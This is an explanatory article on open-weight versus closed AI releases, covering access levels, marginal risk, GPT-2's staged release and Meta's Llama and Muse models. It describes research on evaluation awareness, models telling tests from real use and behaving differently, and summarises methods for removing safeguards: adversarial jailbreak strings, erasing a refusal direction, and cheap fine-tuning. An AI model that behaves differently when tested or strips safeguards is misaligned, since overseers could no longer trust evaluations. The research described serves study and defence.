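# Open-weight release, closed release, and whether staged or structured disclosure can reconcile them

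## Levels of access to an AI model

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the data or code used to train it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service, often an API (application programming interface) that takes users' inputs and returns the model's outputs.

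Developers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether it is more responsible to publish a model's weights or keep them closed. Publishing the weights lets any scientist inspect, modify and reproduce the model. It also lets anyone remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with harmful tasks, and the developer cannot recall the files. Keeping the weights closed preserves the developer's control, but outsiders must then take the developer's word for much of what they want to know. Some arrangements lie in between. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, leaving time between them to gather evidence or prepare defences. Structured access limits who can use a model and what they can do with it. Vetted auditors are outside examiners, approved in advance, who see confidential material and report on it.

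The dispute is also commercial. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reported that more than 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter on 24 July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

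### What a developer can release

Developers can release more than a model's weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in a legal taxonomy of AI openness, distinguish compute, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (standing instructions that accompany a user's input). Developers can also publish documentation and the results of their own evaluations. Many releases described as "open" contain little beyond the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) avoid calling such a model open source, partly because nobody can rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data. A fully open model comes with weights, training data and training code.

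In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, described release options as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. By 2025 the gradient looked too narrow a basis for judging risks and benefits. *Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, distinguishes between releasing a component and making it accessible. It divides access into resourcing (such as whether people can afford the hardware), technical usability (how much expertise is needed) and utility (such as whether the model handles the user's language or long enough inputs). Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which the paper priced at $200,000 or more, excluding servers. The closed GPT-4 cost $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. A university department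 may therefore have less practical access to an open-weight model than to a closed one. High costs also limit misuse, although a cheap hosting service or an easy chat interface makes a model more accessible to everyone, including people who would misuse it.

### From no access to full openness

Evaluators have black-box access when they can see only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access when they can reach its weights or internal computations, either on their own machine or remotely. Access between these two is often called "grey-box", but the term's meaning varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for partial views of the internals, such as output probabilities, and for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour. *AI Forensics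 Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for a company that has the logs and prompts of a model it deploys but no access to the internals. Describing the specific access an outsider has is therefore clearer than using the label.

| Level | What a scientist can do | What a misuser can do | What the developer can still monitor, change or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Read the developer's own reports | Nothing, short of theft | Everything |
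| Black-box API | Send inputs and measure behaviour | Ask for harmful help and try to talk the model past its safeguards | Sees the traffic; can filter it, block accounts or replace the model |
| API with output probabilities | Also measure how likely the model was to write something it did not write | Also infer details of the model's size and design | As above; can also switch the probabilities off |
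| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a variant and draw out hidden abilities | Train safeguards away, on the developer's servers | Can screen the training data, test the variant and delete it |
| Remote white-box access | Read and change internal computations, within agreed terms | Study how safeguards fail; try to reconstruct parts of the model | Keeps the weights, can log each operation and can end the arrangement |
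| Downloadable weights | Inspect, alter and rerun one fixed version indefinitely | Remove trained-in safeguards, run the model unobserved, pass on copies | Can stop its own downloads and publish a replacement; has no hold on existing copies |
| Full openness | Also trace behaviour to training data and, with enough compute, retrain | Also rebuild the model with harmful material added | The same as for downloadable weights |

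The levels are not strictly ordered, since a service may offer fine-tuning but hide the output probabilities. It also matters who gets access. A public API is open to almost anyone, while a developer can choose the few people who receive remote white-box access. Most current third-party evaluations use only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### One question at each level

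Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It matters because safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better during them than in real use.

A researcher with no access to a model can only read what others publish about it. OpenAI has published a study of its own frontier models' reasoning about being evaluated, and acknowledges that awareness of evaluations has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's system card (a developer's technical report on a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training. Both disclosures are useful, but the researcher cannot check either of them.

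An API lets a researcher run her own experiments. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model, asked it several closed questions about where the record came from, and scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Frontier models can evidently tell tests from real use when asked. This method cannot show whether they do so unasked, or what happens inside them. It is also sensitive to the choice of questions, since those that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Others can repeat the study with the public code and data for as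 long as the developers keep serving the same models.

Output probabilities show what a model was inclined to write and did not. Aranguri, in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, took the sentence "The user might be testing" and computed how likely a model was to produce it at each sentence break in its reasoning. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's successive tokens, each given the reasoning so far:

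P(sentence) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scoring a single sampled answer this way separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the answers that openly mentioned a test reached only 0.75, even with 100 samples per prompt. A researcher could use the method on a closed model only if the service returned probabilities for words she inserts into the model's reasoning, and others could repeat her work only while the service kept that feature.

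Hosted fine-tuning would let her train a model to have a known behavior and then check whether her instruments detect it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) more often in settings that resembled an evaluation. They then suppressed all detectable talk of testing in the models' reasoning. A gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary settings remained, at 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. A transcript that does not mention testing is therefore weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test. But the researchers deliberately altered these models, and anyone repeating the experiment on a hosted service would need the same base model and training options.

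White-box access finally reaches the question as she put it. The usual tool is a linear probe, which looks for a direction in the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it works) that separates two kinds of input. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) was an early use of it for this purpose. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one is framed for a real user (x⁺) and the other for an evaluator (x⁻). Subtracting the activations a within each pair and averaging gives the direction:

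v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

A new prompt's score is the projection of its activations onto the unit vector along v, and a low score puts the prompt on the evaluator's side. A developer could let the researcher do all this remotely on a closed frontier model, and her result would be direct evidence about that model. However, a sceptic could check the result only with permission from the developer, whose own model it concerns.

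Heidari and colleagues needed no permission because they used six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. An AI judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test (the correlation stayed below 0.19). But when the team shifted the activations towards the side the probe associates with tests, testing came up more in several models' answers.

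There is good reason to hesitate before treating this as proof. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary user requests in the format of exam questions. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, classed 94.5% of them as tests. When the training examples mixed format and purpose, the error fell to 7.2%. Heidari and colleagues' matched pairs answer part of this objection, but they still checked their probe on benchmark questions against chat logs, which differ in topic, style and length. Other results weaken the claim further. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the signal across 35 open-weight models, but pushing activations along it hardly changed behaviour in the three families tried. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes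 had a median score of 0.661, and probes built from contrasting prompts scored around chance. The researcher can therefore say with some confidence that the models carry a usable signal, but with much less confidence that it amounts to a concept of being tested. She can say this because anyone could take the same weights and try to disprove the finding. Devbunova did so with a single graphics processor and published the code.

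Full openness also lets researchers investigate where the behaviour came from. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo 3 models with their training data and copies saved during training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) ran the same 444 safety prompts on copies from successive stages. After general pretraining, only about 1.2% of the reasoning texts mentioned a test. The rate was much higher after the model trained on example answers, fell after it learned from preferred and rejected answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. The training data may explain the first rise. For the 6,735 safety prompts they examined, 21% of the example answers, which another model had written, already mentioned a test. They could not check the second rise in the same way because the developer had not released the answers the model produced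 during reinforcement learning.

These details concern a model trained quite differently from current frontier systems, and Bharadwaj and Kirk say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to those systems. Size may also matter, since Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the signal sits at different depths in models of different sizes. For the closed models that most people use, researchers have only the API and the system card.

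### The case for publishing weights and the case against

Permanence is perhaps the least appreciated scientific benefit of downloadable weights. A provider can change the model behind an API without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, but a local copy stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file. A published experiment on a closed model may become impossible to repeat because the model is no longer available. Being able to inspect and modify a model also matters, as the probes show, and many groups can do both at once without agreeing on what to look for. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, credits open-weight models with more transparency and wider testing for flaws. Hospitals and banks also benefit because they can run a model without sending confidential data to its developer.

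The same freedom creates security risks. UK AISI warns that users can remove trained-in safeguards quickly and cheaply, and that nobody oversees what they do next. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to another task. Removing the files from a download site slows their spread but doesn't stop it. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Licences are weak protection too. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, in which the companies conclude that organisations running such models may have to supply the controls that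 a provider would otherwise handle.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a partial remedy, because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. UK AISI and its research partners found this filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. The filtering is imperfect, and UK AISI does not claim that any current technique guarantees safety.

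Even when a model is closed, users get past its safeguards with prompts, thieves can steal its weights, and competitors can train imitations on its outputs. SecureWorld reported that, in the week of the July 2026 letter, the White House accused a Chinese AI startup of stealing proprietary technology. Giving outsiders deeper access adds further risk. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. As long as the weights do not get out, the developer can still respond by blocking an account, tightening a filter or withdrawing the model.

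### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A list of harms that a model could assist does not measure this, because if a search engine already gives an attacker the same instructions, the model adds little risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, presented a framework for assessing marginal risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, soon used the idea as the basis for its 2024 report on powerful models with widely available weights. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, had called for the report.

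The agency counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with published weights than with closed ones, and greater than what smaller models or other technologies, such as search engines, already bring. It also had to come from future releases rather than from weights already in circulation, because a restriction can do little about files that people have already copied.

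That last comparison is a weakness of the framework. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. The NTIA recognized part of this problem when it cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The capability lag also matters. This is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. When the lag is short, withholding any one model's weights prevents less, and defenders have less time to prepare.

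Getting evidence is a harder problem, as the NTIA conceded, because most research on what these models can do uses models that are already released, and it reveals little about the next one. Proof that would justify withholding a model's weights might therefore emerge only after their release. To get it earlier, researchers have to test the model while it is still closed, with whatever access its developer allows.

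## GPT-2 in 2019: release in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

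The model was weak by today's standards. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other researchers to reproduce the model, but hoped withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and leave time for discussion.

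In its February post, OpenAI promised a public discussion in six months but did not commit to further releases. In May it "revised its stance", as MIT Technology Review put it, and announced that it would release larger versions in stages and share the unreleased sizes with selected partners. It hoped to use both methods for future models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the source for the timeline below, except for the exact August date, which comes from OpenAI's blog.

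| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | First version of the report on the release, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

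(OpenAI's early posts gave 117, 345 and 762 million for the first three sizes.)

Four outside groups joined as partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. In an early form of structured access, OpenAI gave partners the model, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both, under strict terms. Partners could use the model only for purposes agreed in advance and had to report every four weeks. They also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, so OpenAI could block the publication of research on its own model, though only on safety grounds.

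### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first tests, a person picked the model's better attempts, as a propagandist might. 72% of one group of readers judged such stories credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up*. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in that post, but wrote that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

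Kreps and McCain then ran a test without the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read one story apiece and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The 355-million model scored statistically significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between those two was not significant.

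This is the only result that OpenAI tied directly to its next step. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* that the small gain over the 774-million-parameter model made it "more inclined to release" the largest one. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The largest model's best stories also already did better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

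The choice of baseline matters more. The largest model scored 0.19 points above the 774-million-parameter model but 0.84 above the 355-million-parameter model, the largest OpenAI had published before August. The fourth stage looked like a small addition because the third was already out, which is the weakness of marginal risk as a test.

Detection got harder as the models grew. In May, OpenAI published a simple detector based on how often words and pairs of words appeared. It was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much better when GPT-2's output was limited to the 40 most likely next words at each step. For the November release, OpenAI adapted RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to analysing text rather than writing it, and reached about 95% accuracy on the largest model's output.

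OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector with 95% accuracy would flag too many genuine articles. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles online are machine-written and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine articles, so about five in six flagged articles would be genuine. OpenAI accepted that detectors would need help from human judgement and from metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

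Researchers disagreed about whether defenders needed the weights to detect generated text. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a similar model called Grover, argued for releasing large text generators because they found that such a generator was the best detector of its own output. But Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text more accurately than a GPT-2 model of comparable size did. Training that kind of detector required only sample texts, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 of them per model and setting in May, while it still held back the two largest models. These samples do not help detect text from fine-tuned versions, however, because making those versions requires the weights or a fine-tuning service.

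The partners at Middlebury, who study terrorism and extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist) and generated about 50 prompted texts from each resulting model. An analysis of vocabulary and topics showed that the texts mostly matched the ideology of the writing used for fine-tuning. Grover's online detector missed most of them, but it rarely flagged human writing as machine-generated. The team still considered the detector useful, because an analyst who sees even 1% or 2% of an account's posts flagged has grounds for suspicion. The team had not yet tested whether readers would find the propaganda convincing. In November, Solaiman and colleagues still described the Oregon work on bias and the Texas work on detection as under way, so OpenAI published the largest model without final results from two of its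 four partners.

OpenAI also monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but most had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by the May release. It found no code for spam or phishing and no clear case of large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits. Criminal groups and state agencies do not plan in public, several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting such attackers. The monitoring therefore provided fair evidence about amateurs but almost none about the people best able to run a disinformation campaign.

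### Outsiders build the largest model

The day after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard estimated that building a copy of GPT-2 would cost about $50,000 for 80 graphics processors over a month, and perhaps twice that with trial and error (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, 2019). He expected the first copy to take at least a couple of months.

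In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent €600 to €800 of his own money and about 200 hours on it. Google had lent him the expensive hardware through a free research programme. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

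Leahy's model was much worse than OpenAI's. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, it had a perplexity of 109.47, against 8.63 for GPT-2 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text). Leahy wrote in his *Addendum* that the model was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2. He still held it back, partly because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better one.

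Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, came much closer. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and used about $50,000 worth of computing time provided by Google. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. They published their weights between OpenAI's August and November releases, arguing that many others could do the same and that defenders needed such models. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and failed. OpenAI complained that it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got.

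OpenAI's restriction thus kept a working model of this size off the public internet for six to nine months. It was less effective at preventing private replication, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some kinds of delay may still be worthwhile. Leahy's failure suggests that not everyone can immediately reproduce a model from a published method, and six months is long enough to build a first detector for generated text.

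Replication removed the safety reason for delaying the final release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could rebuild the model whatever OpenAI decided. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Replication has since become much cheaper. According to a note by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, reproduced in Willison (2026), the original training run cost about $43,000, while training a slightly better model in early 2026 cost about $73.

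### The dispute over withholding

Much of the academic reaction in February was hostile. Howard reported that many language researchers saw nothing special in GPT-2 and thought OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract publicity. He disagreed with the first charge because the model stunned laypeople and because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step. The publicity charge is hard to settle because it concerns motives. OpenAI got a great deal of press coverage, but a year earlier it had written that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing.

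Other critics said that OpenAI had not demonstrated any harm. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that withholding the full model was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. It compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which did little damage to society because everyone knows that people can fake photographs. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself. OpenAI claimed only that the danger was plausible and that a delay would give people time to prepare.

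Howard ended up undecided about this. He thought it had some merit, since security researchers who find a flaw usually warn those affected before publishing the details, and he did not want AI developers to skip that step. But he also pointed out that a foreign government could easily find $100,000 to train its own model, whereas small organisations could not, and so would be unable to study the technology or defend against it.

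OpenAI's analysis supports him on this point. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or middling skills, the same group that monitoring had found to pose little threat. The four partnerships, each negotiated separately, did little for the academics who had no access, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted that the arrangement did not scale.

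Some participants later changed their views. Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, which releases open-weight models, and EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* cites him in arguing that delay is not a solution. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, looked back on what he called "some very confident claims". Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that justifying present policy with imagined future risks is a big problem, because nobody can tell when those risks will arrive or how severe they will be. Clark still supports the announcement's less noticed proposal that governments should monitor what AI systems can do.

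### No evidence that would have stopped it

GPT-2 was an easy test of staged release because the model struggled to write a coherent page. OpenAI could not tell whether the absence of observed misuse meant that the delay had worked, that attackers had stayed hidden, or that there was never much to misuse. The stages also contributed less than one might expect from the schedule. OpenAI had trained all four sizes before the first announcement, so it and its partners could study the largest one directly. The credibility survey and the detector tests did not depend on publishing the smaller models. Publication did show how the public used those models. This evidence was mostly encouraging, with programmers and writers building autocomplete tools, but it came from models weaker than the largest one.

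OpenAI never specified what result would make it stop, and even clear evidence of harm could have halted only the stages still to come. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan, but not how serious either would have to be. Several later findings were unfavourable. Readers found the stories credible, the best detector fell well short of the accuracy that OpenAI considered necessary, and Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model to their purposes. OpenAI continued the release each time. It may have been right to proceed, given how little the largest model added by then, but nobody else could check the decision because OpenAI had set no thresholds in advance for credibility, detection rate or number of incidents. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this gap when they wrote of an "urgent need" for principled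 ways to make such decisions.

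## Meta from Llama to Muse: weights opened, leaked and withheld

OpenAI released GPT-2 one size at a time, whereas Meta has mostly controlled access through licences and by choosing which models to publish. In 2023 it gave its large language model LLaMA to approved researchers. It then published the weights of the next three generations, and since April 2026 it has kept its strongest models closed while opening weaker ones.

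| Date | Model | Who can have the weights | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA, up to 65 billion parameters | Approved researchers, then anyone after a leak | Non-commercial research only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2, up to 70 billion | Anyone; Meta held back one size | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion | Anyone | Same user limit |
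| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Anyone; Meta held back the largest version | Same user limit; no rights for EU-based developers |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta | |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion | Anyone | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta | |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | Anyone | Separate licence for larger companies that sell access to it |

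### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved received them under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum.

The arrangement was fragile because every approved applicant got a complete copy, and only the licence stopped them from passing it on. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. By contrast, OpenAI had shared the unreleased GPT-2 models with only four partners.

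Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them, but copies kept circulating. The company told reporters that some people had tried to bypass the approval process, and that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They thought Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread because so little protected it, and they asked how the company had assessed the risks before releasing it. They also noted that LLaMA wrote a message asking for money while posing as someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. This was a fair criticism of LLaMA's safeguards, since Meta had not trained it to refuse anything, but weaker evidence of marginal risk, because a swindler can write such a message unaided.

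### Open weights under a licence

Meta stopped vetting researchers and in July 2023 let anyone who accepted the licence download Llama 2 and use it commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release needed separate permission, a condition that affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. The licence also banned developers from using Llama 2's outputs to improve other companies' language models. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, or deliberate attacks to find the model's flaws. It published neither the training data nor a list of the data's sources. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling the model open source.

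When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it began allowing developers to use the model's outputs to train other models, provided that the new models' names began with "Llama". Meta still did not release the training data.

On the same day, Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed rivals, and said developers wanted models they could adapt, run cheaply and keep under their own control. On safety, he argued that many people can inspect an open model, and that large institutions with more computing power can keep small-scale attackers in check. He also thought secrecy would do little to stop China, because Chinese spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. The LLaMA leak is poor evidence that spies could do this, since Meta had handed out the files itself.

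Zuckerberg was frank about the commercial reasons. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing their weights cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's platform, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's. Neither reason committed Meta to openness if its business changed. Earlier that year he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed in a way that made doing so irresponsible.

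Meta published two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. It also previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released. Llama 4's terms granted no rights to people or companies based in the European Union, although Europeans could use products others had built with the models.

Two disputes about Llama 4 show which claims outsiders can check when a model's weights are public but its training data is not. Meta had advertised a high rank on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, but had entered a variant tuned for conversation. The published version ranked far lower when the site tested it. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics also alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated the training data. Meta denied this, and outsiders could not check without the data.

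### What people did with the weights

Meta said in March 2025 that Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. That count includes repeated and automated downloads, so it is weak evidence of how many people used the models or what they used them for. Individual research projects are better evidence of how the models were used.

Stanford researchers released Alpaca in March 2023. They had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Alpaca followed instructions well enough to show that a university group could now study this kind of assistant. The researchers soon took down the public demonstration, citing costs and the model's tendency to invent facts, but left the training recipe online.

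Other researchers used the weights to find flaws in closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The search needs the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output. A black-box API does not provide gradients, so the team ran the search on Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, and then tried the strings on other models. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. The work alerted defenders to a weakness in models whose weights they could not see, but it also gave attackers a method.

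*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models, including versions of Llama, and located a direction in each model's activations that controlled whether it refused. Erasing that direction stopped most refusals without further training. Defenders learned how easily this safeguard could be removed, and hobbyists soon used the technique to publish models that refuse almost nothing. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) had already reported using fine-tuning to remove the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200.

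The best-documented military case adds detail to the allegations that Özcan and colleagues mention. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an army institute, had built ChatBIT from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta called the use unauthorised and dismissed the model as old. Within days, it announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, an exception to its ban on military applications. Meta's licence did not prevent the Chinese use, but the case is not evidence that the use did any damage, because Reuters did not establish that China had put ChatBIT into service.

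### Muse: closed first, open later

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was warning that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). The company had just paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling business, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer.

Wang's group launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through Meta's website and app, with API access for selected users. Meta had previously withheld Behemoth and, in 2023, a speech generator called Voicebox, but it had never kept a whole generation of its main language model closed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* therefore overstated the change when it described Muse Spark as Meta's first model without open weights. Developers who had built on Llama were worried. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars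 Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

The Next Web (2026) offered a commercial explanation: publishing a model gives its design to the rivals Meta is trying to catch up with. This fits the order of events, since Meta favoured openness while it sold no model access and its models trailed the leaders, then closed the first model that came near them.

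Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open Muse model, on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. The weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. On the same day, Meta promised to release the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, in "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

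*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 as a closed model on 2 September and had not decided whether to publish its weights. On 12 October Meta announced two more closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed rival the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (Arab48, 2026) relayed a report that this was version 1.2 with extra safety training, to suit it for use outside the controls on Meta's own services. If so, Meta had already announced three newer models by the time outsiders could download version 1.2.

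Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model. Each specialised layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, about 5%. This saves computation but not storage, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Heavily compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights would fill about 408 gigabytes. Meta says the model runs on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers with Apple's M5 Ultra chips, and a small laboratory or a small criminal group could afford these.
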